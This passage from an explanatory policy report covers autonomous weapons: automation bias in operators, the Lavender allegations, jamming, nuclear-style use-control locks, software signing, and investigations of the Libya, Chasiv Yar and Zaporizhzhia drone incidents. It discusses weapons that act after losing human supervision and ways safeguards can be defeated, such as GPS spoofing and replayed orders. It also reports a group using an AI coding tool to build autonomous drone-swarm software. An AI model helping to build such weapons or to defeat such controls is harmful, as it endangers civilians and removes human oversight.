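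The cadets did better than the public, but it is unclear why. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. There were only two possible answers, so the public's practice score of 52% was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

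The figures for rejecting correct advice are probably too high, because they seem to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which gives about 519 rounds with advice. The study's count is 516, nearly all of them. Some people do wrongly dismiss good advice, but these figures do not show how many.

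The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Operators in the field will also have to rely on what testers tell them, so a misleading test report could make them less careful.

Results would probably be worse in combat, for several reasons. The participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a munition in confirm mode would probably send its operator a picture already labelled "tank". The AI's advice was wrong about half the time, but a weapon good enough to field would be right far more often. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate.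 The experiment also could not test whether people notice a danger that the AI has failed to mention.

Some of this suggests simple improvements. The screen could hide the software's label until the operator has answered, or require the operator to check a second source when the answer and the label disagree. Either change would take time, so one person could supervise fewer drones.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

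Lavender is an Israeli military system that organises intelligence on suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Like Maven, it doesn't control weapons, so it falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon. It has become the best-known system to raise the fear that people will approve whatever a computer recommends.

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the main allegations on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. He relied on six unnamed sources, according to The Conversation. They said that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024) and marked tens of thousands as suspects. Longreads (2024) quotes the passages about supervision. Early in the war, the army allegedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One source described the staff as a "rubber stamp" and said he usually spent about 20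 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The system was reportedly wrong in about 10% of cases.

If these claims are true, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how short it was. Among 1,000 marked people, about 100 would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch any women among those 100 but clear all the men. Twenty seconds spent comparing the name with an independent source would be more useful than five minutes confirming the target's sex.

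An army might accept such a check because it is fast. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 1,000 names in under six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

The Israeli military denied the allegations at once. It said it had no AI for identifying terrorists or predicting who might be one, and that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts" (The Washington Times, 2024). In a longer reply, published that June and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence. Under the procedures described in the reply, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The procedures also forbid attacks based only on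 an entry in the database.

The two sides contradict each other about what Lavender produces, and an engineer with access to it could find out whether it scores people. They could both be right about supervision, because the IDF describes its rules and Abraham's source described what he did. The IDF's denial would be much more convincing if the IDF reported how long analysts spend on a target, how many of the tools' suggestions they reject and how many mistakes they discover later.

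Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong to say that officers had only seconds to decide. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target the commanders required. That would shift responsibility from the officers at the screens to the commanders who set that requirement, but it would not reduce the danger to men wrongly marked as targets.

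Outsiders cannot resolve this. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the army used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the claims without complete access to the systems. The 20-second figure comes from one person describing his own work. That is good reason to investigate, but not enough to show what most officers did.

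### How jamming removes the supervisor

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone needs a radio link, which a jammer breaks by flooding the frequency with noise. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone is close to the enemy's jammer and far from its pilot. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose the video feed in the last seconds before impact, when a check of the target would be most up to date.

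Suppose a brigade launches 100 drones and jamming defeats 60 of them on their final approach. A module like the Kolibri's, which holds its lock on a target after the link fails, could save many of those 60. The enemy then moves its jammers forward, so pilots lose their video feed before they have found a target. The obvious next step is to let the drone search by itself, as one Ukrainian developer says happened near Chasiv Yar. Both changes make military sense, but they also put more time between the last human decision and impact.

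A commander can decide in advance what a drone does when it loses its link:

- It can disarm itself or return, which is safest for bystanders but lets an enemy defeat the whole fleet by switching on a jammer.
- It can continue to the target that the pilot selected, which preserves a human choice that may be out of date.
- It can look for a new target, which leaves only the limits set before launch to protect anyone.

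A time limit makes the second option safer. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres in ten seconds, so a commander might let it continue if it is within that distance of its target and make it disarm itself if it is farther away. Some forces also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes the link immune to radio jamming. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the operator watch until impact.

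Jamming also exposes a weak point in the ICRC's proposals. They require supervision "to the maximum extent feasible" and accept self-destruction where it is not feasible. An armed force facing heavy jamming could say that supervision is never feasible and rely on a self-destruct timer, which only limits how long a drone can make mistakes. If states adopt this exception, they should also set much tighter limits on area and surroundings, and require a force to explain why a cable or another weapon would not have worked.

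### "Meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urges states to act now to preserve that control. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", from Directive 3000.09.

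Suppose a commander studies fresh photographs of an empty stretch of desert, draws a box around it and launches the munition in hunt mode for 40 minutes with no radio link. The commander has exercised judgement, and American officials could find the level of judgement appropriate. Many supporters of meaningful human control would object that nobody could stop the munition after launch. They might accept it with a ten-minute limit, or insist on a radio link.

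The American phrase fits the law of war well, because the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful but doesn't require them to steer the weapon. It also allows for guns that must fire at incoming missiles faster than a person can react. Its weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment.

"Meaningful human control" depends on whether a person could have changed the outcome. This makes it a better test for rubber-stamping, because an officer who never examines the evidence has little real control over who dies. But "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", and people with full control of a weapon can still make bad decisions, as the crew of the Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner.

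Diplomats have sometimes used both ideas together. In 2022 a group of 70 states called for people to exert "appropriate control, judgment and involvement", as the ICRC notes. US Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a different phrase, "ultimate human responsibility". The Senate Armed Services Committee added his measure to its draft defence bill in June 2026. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the measure would write Directive 3000.09 into law and block the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Because the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, writing it into law would not by itself create that requirement. Someone can also be responsible without having any control, since a court can hold a commander responsible for a drone that nobody could recall.

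An auditor cannot check any of these phrases as they stand. Two honest auditors could watch the same operator approve the same 120 requests and disagree about whether the control was meaningful or the judgement appropriate. They could, however, check the five things a supervisor needs:

| Need | Evidence | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Tests of what the operator knows about the weapon's mistakes; the age of the information about the area | People can pass a test and forget the answer under fire |
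| Time | Logs of when each request arrived and when the operator answered | A long check may be a careless one |
| Link | The share of each flight with live video | The video may be too blurred to help |
| Authority | Records of refusals and what happened to the people who refused | A lack of refusals may mean good software or frightened operators |
| Ability to stop | Trials of how long a recall takes | Jamming in war may be worse than in the trial |

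Governments would still have to agree on thresholds, such as how old a photograph can be or how quickly a recall must work. They could use the same thresholds with either phrase. The United States could publish them as its interpretation of "appropriate" for a particular weapon, without accepting the other side's wording.

The most direct check would be to plant mistakes, as some airports do with baggage screeners by adding images of guns to X-rays of ordinary luggage. An armed force could occasionally send its operators a recorded picture of a tractor labelled "tank", with software that prevents any real attack, and count how often they approve the attack. By the 3/*n* rule, an operator who rejects all 30 planted mistakes might still approve as many as one in ten. Testing a whole unit would give a tighter estimate of its average error rate, but the force would also need each operator's results,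 because a good average can hide one person who approves everything.

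## Preventing unauthorised use

Having a careful operator offers little protection if an unauthorised person takes the controls or someone has changed what the weapon will attack. Armed forces have the most experience of this problem with nuclear weapons, many of which have carried coded locks since the 1960s. Cheap drones seldom have anything similar, partly for good reasons.

### Six ways to lose control of a weapon

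People authorised to use a weapon can exceed their orders. In April 2002 an American fighter pilot over Afghanistan saw gunfire on the ground, and a controller told him to hold fire. The pilot announced that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. The Air Force later found him guilty of dereliction of duty. The usual safeguard is to require a second person's consent, which is hard to impose on a pilot who believes he is under attack but much easier to impose on a drone crew far from the target.

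Enemies and thieves can take weapons. When Iraqi units fled Mosul in June 2014, Islamic State fighters captured large stocks of American-made weapons and vehicles, then used them in later battles. Guards and inventories make such losses less likely, and a coded lock can stop whoever takes a weapon from using it.

An intruder can get into the control link. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had recorded unencrypted video from Predator drones, but they found no sign that anyone had taken control of a drone. Encryption stops outsiders from viewing the data sent over a link, and authentication stops them from sending commands.

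Someone can alter a weapon's software. In 2011 malicious software infected computers at the Nevada base from which American crews flew armed drones. The Air Force said the infection had not reached the flight controls, so the case shows only that outsiders' code can get close to a weapon. The main safeguard is signed software, which a weapon will not run if anyone has changed it.

Buyers can pass weapons on to others even when their agreements with the seller forbid it. In 2019 journalists found that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had given American-made weapons to militias in Yemen, in breach of their agreements with Washington. Sellers rely on such agreements and on occasional checks of where the weapons are. The U.S. Department of Defense uses its existing export approval process for foreign sales of autonomous weapons, and its Directive 3000.09 does not specifically require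 those weapons to have a lock or an expiry date.

Finally, a commander can stretch a permission. For part of the Vietnam War, American aircraft could bomb certain targets in North Vietnam only in response to an enemy threat. In late 1971 General John Lavelle told his crews to assume that threat was always present, and some of them filed false reports of enemy fire. He lost his command after a sergeant wrote to a senator. White House tapes released decades later show that by February 1972 President Nixon had privately approved a looser reading of the rule, so it is still unclear how far Lavelle exceeded his authority.

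Written limits and automatic logs make this kind of drift easier to see, but only if reviewers compare the latest limit with the original. If a commander enlarges the imaginary munition's box by 20% ten times, the box ends up about six times its original size, though no single increase looks large.

### How nuclear weapons got their locks

In 1960 a group from Congress and the American weapons laboratories toured NATO bases in Europe. On one German airfield they found an aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear weapons on board and a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot left without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

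President Kennedy wondered whether American control of the nuclear weapons sent to allies "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He stopped sending more until plans for locks were under way. His order of 6 June 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (NSAM 160), covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. A memo attached to the order listed possible aims for a lock, each technically harder to achieve than the last. They included stopping one disturbed person from using a weapon, meeting the legal requirement for American control, and preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops when tension was high.

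A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The first ones were three-digit combination locks. Later versions let two people each hold half of the code, and the newest type takes 12 digits and disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts. A thief who tried one code every five seconds could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 14 hours. Assuming a 12-digit lock allows ten attempts, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 100 billion.

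Thieves can also bypass a lock, as car thieves do when they hot-wire an ignition. Designers therefore put the PAL deep inside the weapon. They also made some weapons ruin their own essential parts if anyone tampers with them, leaving a bomb that only the factory can repair.

The American military resisted PALs at first, fearing that they would fail in a war. It accepted them partly because locks let it spread weapons across more bases, making them harder to destroy in one attack, without giving up control of them. Even so, the defence secretary discovered in 1974 that many short-range nuclear weapons still had no PAL. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the separate launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nobody would have to wait for the codes. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight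 zeros to enable a Minuteman. If Blair was right, a document certifying that every missile had a coded lock would have been accurate but would have given almost no assurance against unauthorised use.

Britain relied more on people. According to Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* (2007), until 1998 crews could arm the country's air-dropped nuclear bombs with a bicycle lock key, without a code or a second key. The Ministry of Defence has defended the lack of PALs on its Trident submarines, arguing that such locks are "not relevant" there because a launch needs a coordinated effort by key members of a crew of 150 (AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). This argument is reasonable for one rogue officer, but it doesn't address a false order that most of the crew believes.

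### From warheads to drones

A PAL is one part of what American officials call "use control", the measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. The middle column below draws on two Department of Defense texts, the handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety* and *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996). The right-hand column lists suggested equivalents for the munition.

| Safeguard | On nuclear weapons | On the munition |
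|---|---|---|
| Custody | American units keep weapons meant for allies until valid orders reach both forces | The unit stores warheads apart from airframes until it has orders |
| Two-person rule | Two people are present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action | Two people must each enter a code to switch on hunt mode |
| Coded lock | The weapon will not arm without the code | A code unlocks one munition for one mission, then expires |
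| Flight sensor | The warhead arms only after sensing the motion of a real launch or release | The munition arms only in flight and inside its box |
| Disablement on command | A person can disable essential parts without an explosion | The operator can make it erase its software |
| Protection against tampering | Interference destroys essential parts automatically | Opening the case erases the software and codes |

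Not every American nuclear weapon has every feature. People with access to the weapons must also pass screening of their health, work record and judgement, and are checked repeatedly afterwards. An army could not screen every drone pilot this way, but it could screen the few people who can approve new software or issue codes.

Software signing lets a munition detect changes to its approved software. The office that approves the software calculates a short "fingerprint" from it and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Each time the munition starts, it recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint, so the check fails and the munition won't start.

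A signature shows who approved the software but doesn't prove that it is safe. In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had added their own code to updates from SolarWinds, an American software company, before the company signed them. About 18,000 customers, including US government departments, downloaded the updates. Signing also has to cover the settings. Otherwise a soldier could switch the munition from confirm to hunt mode in a menu and it would still pass the check, because the signed software is unchanged. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature, so the munition has to block any version older than its latest update.

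Authentication protects orders in a similar way. Each order carries a code calculated from its contents and a secret key, so the munition can reject an order from anyone without the key. The order also needs a serial number, or an enemy could record a genuine "attack" order and play it back later. Every munition should have its own key, since an enemy who extracts a shared key from one captured munition could give orders to all the others. None of these measures stops an enemy from jamming the orders.

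A geographic limit works only if the weapon measures its position correctly. In a 2012 demonstration, University of Texas researchers used false GPS signals to make a small civilian drone miscalculate its position. An enemy who did the same to the munition could move its box to a different place without changing the software. A timer is harder to interfere with because it needs no outside signal, so the munition's 40-minute limit would still work.

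Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the 2012 US directive limited only the duration of an attack. The 2023 version also limits the area, and he concludes that under it the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". But because commanders set these limits, they restrain the weapon more than they restrain a commander who keeps enlarging the permitted area.

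### Why cheap weapons seldom carry a lock

Cost is the simplest reason not to fit drones with code locks. If a secure chip and the work of managing its codes add $50 to a $500 drone (invented figures), a budget of $50 million buys about 91,000 drones instead of 100,000. Somebody also has to get the right codes to the right units every day, often under fire. Nuclear forces manage codes for a small number of weapons that may sit in storage for decades, while a drone may reach the front and explode within a week.

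A lock also protects a drone less than it protects a nuclear weapon. The enemy can remove the drone's locked circuit board, fit a cheap replacement and fly the same airframe with the same explosive. This is hard to do with a nuclear weapon whose lock is buried among parts that a thief cannot replace. An attacker may not even need to steal a drone, since private developers can now build attack-drone software with AI's help.

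The software that finds and chooses targets is the part most worth locking. A manufacturer could encrypt it and have the military unit supply the key shortly before launch. The key would disappear from the munition's memory when the power went off. A captured munition would then still contain a camera, a motor and a warhead, but it could not find or choose targets.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate, Feaver (2017) calls this the "always/never dilemma" because measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Giving junior commanders the power to launch makes it harder for an enemy to disable the force with a surprise attack, but it also makes a launch by a confused or disobedient officer more likely. Feaver thinks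 the best balance changes as threats and technology change.

American designers limit the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. The limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in a crash, fire or other credible accident. By the 3/*n* rule, proving the first figure through trials alone would take about three billion trials.

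Designers use independent barriers. If each of two barriers fails in one in 1,000 accidents, both fail in about one in a million, provided that no single cause makes both fail. Requiring two people to approve a launch works the same way and has the same weakness, since both may believe the same forged order. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for deliberate misuse, because a thief, unlike a lightning strike, looks for a way around the barriers.

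A lock that prevents unauthorised use may not be worth having on a cheap drone, because it will sometimes block authorised use too. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones and the lock wrongly blocks 1% of them, so the army loses 100 attacks. If the enemy would otherwise have captured and reused 20 of the drones, many commanders would do without the lock. The same lock would be well worth having on a nuclear weapon, since a single unauthorised detonation could start a nuclear war.

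The army could leave the munition's confirm mode unlocked and require two codes for hunt mode, where a mistake or a theft could do the most harm. If the lock failed, soldiers could still attack targets that they had chosen themselves.

A lock that soldiers find too slow may also make unauthorised use more likely. Feaver describes a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more tempted those subordinates are to find workarounds that the leaders don't know about. A drone crew that waits ten minutes for a code while friendly troops are under attack will soon be tempted to write the code on the case. For nuclear weapons, Feaver proposes better communications and missile defences, which would give leaders more time to decide. For drones, the army could issue codes before a mission and let them expire after it.

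Expiry also matters because a permission can remain valid after the need for it has passed. War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before a president first authorises nuclear use, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. Commanders must adapt during a war, which is hard to combine with tight control. Similarly, a company that has received the codes for hunt mode once will find it easier to use them again, unless each code works for only one mission.

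### When the link to headquarters fails

A lock that needs a code from headquarters also prevents intended use if headquarters cannot send the code. Britain prepares for a loss of contact with its submarines by having each new prime minister write orders for the commanders, which stay in a safe on board. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), a commander who has lost contact must establish over several days that Britain has suffered a catastrophic attack before opening the orders. One of the last tests is whether the BBC's morning radio programme *Today* has gone off the air. A person has still made the decision, but perhaps years before the attack and without knowing what would happen.

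A drone force must choose whether a munition gets permission to strike before launch or in flight. If the munition needs a fresh code in flight, a commander can withhold permission until the last minute, but an enemy can disarm the whole fleet by jamming the signal. If the crew unlocks it on the ground, jamming cannot stop it, but the commander cannot withdraw permission after launch. Unlocking it on the ground for only ten minutes and within one small area limits both problems.

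The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft must not choose new targets if it loses communications. The 2023 version omits this rule. The change may matter less than it seems, because a weapon meant to choose new targets when its link fails would now count as autonomous and normally need senior review. But under the old rule, engineers had to design the weapon to prevent this behaviour, while the new text depends more on what the service intends. Restoring the rule in the next update would be sensible.

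Scharre points to another change that makes network links more important. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they were in the same place as people, who could physically shut them down if they malfunctioned. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered weapons that are located elsewhere and defend a base over a network. If the network fails, nobody may be close enough to shut the weapon down by hand.

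### Promises about nuclear launch

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to keeping humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

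The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 is stricter. It would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, the Arms Control Association reported. It leaves out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

The Biden–Xi statement and the Senate draft cover only the decision itself, so a president could keep such a promise while relying on AI for the warning of an attack, the list of possible responses and the estimate of how much time is left to choose. The 2022 commitment also covers the actions that inform the decision. This wider scope is valuable because the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from the warning system, and Petrov's doubts about that system were the safeguard.

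No treaty lets outsiders examine a nuclear power's launch software or watch its procedures, and governments guard both closely. Every detail of Britain's current arrangements was classified until officials released some for a BBC radio programme in 2008, according to the Nautilus Institute's *United Kingdom*, whose author had worked on those arrangements in the Royal Navy.

Leaders may keep the promises anyway, because they have strong reasons of their own to do so. Feaver told the Senate that a launch system without people had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of strategic leaders had understood it would be extremely foolhardy. Former Soviet officials have said that their designers considered a fully automatic retaliation system in the 1980s but left the final step to officers in a bunker. But self-interest protects less well against gradual change, such as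 software that gives a president a little less time to decide and one recommended option.

### What an auditor can check

Directive 3000.09 requires the technology and data in these weapons to be "auditable by" relevant personnel, which means insiders should be able to check them. The Senate draft would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. Auditors could learn a lot from these records, but to check most safeguards they would also need to examine the weapon.

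| Safeguard | Documents can show | Only the weapon, or a live trial, can show |
|---|---|---|
| Custody and inventory | Whether deliveries, launches, losses and stock add up | Whether the crate contains the munition on the list |
| Two-person rule | Who was on duty and who entered each code | Whether one person could enter both |
| Coded lock | Who holds the codes and how often they change | Whether the lock works and resists tampering |
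| Signed software | Who approved each version and who can sign | Whether the munition runs that version and rejects an altered one |
| Authenticated orders | How the unit issues and cancels keys | Whether the munition ignores forged and replayed orders |
| Limits of place and time | What limits the commander set for each mission | Whether the munition obeys them, even with false GPS signals |
| Self-deactivation | The design and earlier test results | Whether it still works on munitions from the current stock |
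| Transfer conditions | What the buyer promised | Whether the buyer still has the weapons |

An auditor can detect missing munitions by comparing a unit's records with its stock. If a brigade received 1,000 munitions, recorded 350 as launched and 20 as damaged, and has 600 in store, 30 are missing. A dishonest unit could record stolen munitions as launched, so the auditor should also match each recorded launch to a serial number and a flight log.

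Records of what a weapon contains can be wrong even when nobody has falsified them. In August 2007, American airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that all six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed that the warheads had left their storage site.

An auditor can have a munition display its software's fingerprint and compare it with the approved one, but altered software could display the approved fingerprint too. The auditor therefore needs to read the memory directly, using equipment that the military unit being audited does not control and munitions that it did not choose. A government could order the unit to give its own auditors this access, but a foreign inspector would have to negotiate it.

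## Investigating incidents and scrutiny from outside the armed forces

When a weapon kills the wrong people, the first investigators usually come from the armed force that used it. They can question the crew and collect the wreckage before anyone else, but they may have to criticise their own commanders. Anyone who investigates later, such as a parliamentary committee or a reporter, depends heavily on what the weapon and its unit recorded at the time.

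### What a record must hold

Suppose the imaginary munition destroys a tractor and kills the driver. The network may have mistaken the tractor for a tank. An operator may have approved the picture without looking at it, or a soldier may have switched on hunt mode without permission. A commander may have drawn the box around a working farm, or an enemy may have shifted the box with false GPS signals. The crater would look the same in every case, so the investigator needs records to tell these causes apart.

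| Record | What it should contain | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | The pictures and position readings that the munition used | Whether the tractor was recognisable, and whether the munition was where it calculated it was |
| Software version | The fingerprint of the exact software, including the network | Whether the munition ran approved software |
| Target choice and its basis | The label, its score, the next most likely labels, and whether a person approved | Whether the software or a person picked the tractor |
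| Settings | The mode, box, timer and target list, with every change and who made it | Whether the munition obeyed its limits, and who set them |
| Orders | What the commander asked for, and what the crew knew about the area | Whether anyone had authorised the attack, and on what information |
| Times | When each event happened, on one shared clock | Whether anybody could still have stopped the attack |

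Engineers can repeat the munition's decision in a laboratory if they have the sensor data and the exact software. If the network labels the tractor a tank again, they have found a recognition fault. If it doesn't, they should suspect altered software or a false record. For a weapon that keeps learning after it is deployed, they also need a copy of the network saved at the time of the attack, because it may have changed since.

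The basis for a choice is harder to record, because a neural network only produces scores. A score of 91% for "tank" shows how strongly the network favoured that label but not why. Engineers can look for the cause by editing the picture that the network classified. If removing snow from the picture changes the label to "tractor", which is correct, the snow probably caused the error.

Small clock errors can reverse a finding. Suppose the operator's log shows a recall order at 14:09:41 and the munition's log shows the impact at 14:09:46. If a recall takes three seconds to work, the munition seems to have failed to respond to a valid order. But if the munition's clock was running eight seconds fast, the impact happened at 14:09:38, before the operator sent the order.

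Records also help investigators correct witnesses' honest mistakes. The crew of the Vincennes believed that the Iranian airliner was descending, and only the ship's taped radar data showed investigators that it had climbed. But finding a machine fault does not clear the people involved. Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado, but the Army already knew from tests that such mistakes were possible. An investigator therefore needs the weapon's earlier test results and complaints as well as the record of the incident.

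A munition usually destroys its own memory when it explodes, so the record has to be kept elsewhere. The unit can store the software version, settings and orders on the ground before launch. Video is harder to save, because 40 minutes at two megabits a second comes to 600 megabytes, and jamming may block the transmission. A text log of 200 bytes a second would come to less than half a megabyte for the same 40 minutes, so the munition could send it over a much weaker link. Heavy jamming could still cut off the last seconds, which matter most. A foreign government would also want the record sealed so that nobody could edit it afterwards.

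### Three incidents and the records behind them

Three incidents feature in most arguments about whether autonomous weapons have already killed people. Outsiders have very few of the records needed to judge these incidents.

| Record | Libya, 2020 | Near Bakhmut, about 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | None public | None public | None public |
| Software | None public | None public | Investigators recovered readable code |
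| Target choice | Disputed | Anything in a chosen area, according to the developer | Propane tanks, according to one account |
| Settings | No data link needed, according to UN experts | "Terminator mode", with radio links cut, according to press accounts | No link to an operator, according to analysis of the wreckage |
| Orders | None public | None public | None public |
| Times | No time for any single attack | Only the approximate year | The date |

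#### Libya and the Kargu-2

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored an arms embargo, reported on fighting in 2020 between the government in Tripoli and the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that armed drones and loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops. It called some of these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, programmed to attack without a data link, a capability it described as "fire, forget and find".

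News reports described this as the first killing by an autonomous drone, but the panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show that one had attacked in an autonomous mode. Its sentence about hunting down troops also covered remotely piloted drones. The manufacturer, STM, said the Kargu-2 cannot attack unless an operator presses a button.

Wreckage and photographs can show that somebody sent a weapon to Libya, which is what the panel needed to judge a breach of the embargo. That evidence cannot show how a particular drone found its target without the drone's settings and the crew's orders, and the panel had no power to make either side in the war hand those over.

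#### The test near Bakhmut

In 2026, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a Ukrainian combat test around Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the ten drones slammed into a field and killed at least two combatants. He quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead".

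The claim comes from a drone maker who may benefit from a reputation for advanced drones. But it is awkward for his government, which says it fields no such weapons, so he is somewhat less likely to have invented it entirely. Both statements could be true if Ukraine doesn't count a single test as fielding, although the American directive would.

Video from another drone watching the field could confirm the deaths, but could not show what the attacking drones had recognised. If Kokhanovskyy's description is accurate, the choice of area mattered more than the recognition software. An investigator would want to know how the crew had established that only enemy fighters were in the field, and whether the drones could have avoided attacking a soldier who was wounded or surrendering.

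#### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had an experimental AI targeting system. The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

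The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a small model aeroplane. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it carried a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its object-recognition software was unencrypted and investigators could still read it. This evidence is much better than anything public about the other two incidents, although Ukraine is a party to the war and controlled the wreckage.

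The accounts differ on how much the drone decided. According to Katola's headline, it chose its own target. The Insider writes that operators had directed it towards a specific place, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. If the operators chose the specific tanks and the software only had to recognise them on arrival, the Pentagon might class the drone as semi-autonomous. If they left it to find any propane tank, the drone was autonomous. Investigators can learn from the recovered code what the drone was able to recognise, but they would need the Russian crew's orders and settings to learn what the crew had set it to attack.

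It is also unclear whether the targeting software caused the deaths. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, they died because the drone hit the building on its way, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have saved them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that such cases leave a gap in the law, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack and these operators selected only a type of target. Others hold that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for the results and for taking proper precautions. The second view seems workable for Zaporizhzhia. An investigator with the crew's orders could judge whether it was reasonable to send an explosive drone into a city with no way of stopping it, even without knowing what its camera showed. The gap is more serious when a commander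 takes sensible precautions but the software does something nobody could have expected.

The investigators could read the code only because its makers had not protected it. Erasing a munition's software when someone opens the case, as the previous section suggested, would keep it from an enemy but also destroy evidence. An armed force can keep its own copy of every version it fields, but investigators from the other side would still be unable to recover the software from the munition.

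#### What an AI company saw

Records can also exist far from the battlefield. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, said it had disrupted a Russian group trying to develop a fully autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones. The group had used the company's coding tool to write and test the software, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). This is evidence of an attempt to build a weapon, but it does not explain the deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

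The account comes from the company, and outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records. Such records could help an investigator because they may show what developers asked for, what they tested and which faults they already knew about. A developer could avoid leaving them by running a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

### Who can investigate from outside the armed forces

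Legislatures have the strongest formal powers. The US Congress can change the law, subpoena witnesses and documents, and refuse to pay for a weapon. But a committee needs enough votes to use those powers, and the Pentagon can be slow or unwilling to answer. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

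Auditors are better at finding patterns than at explaining a single attack. Congress's auditor, GAO, has a legal right to see most government records, which helped it examine the cuts to the Pentagon's test office. But it can only recommend changes, and the Pentagon can leave them undone for years.

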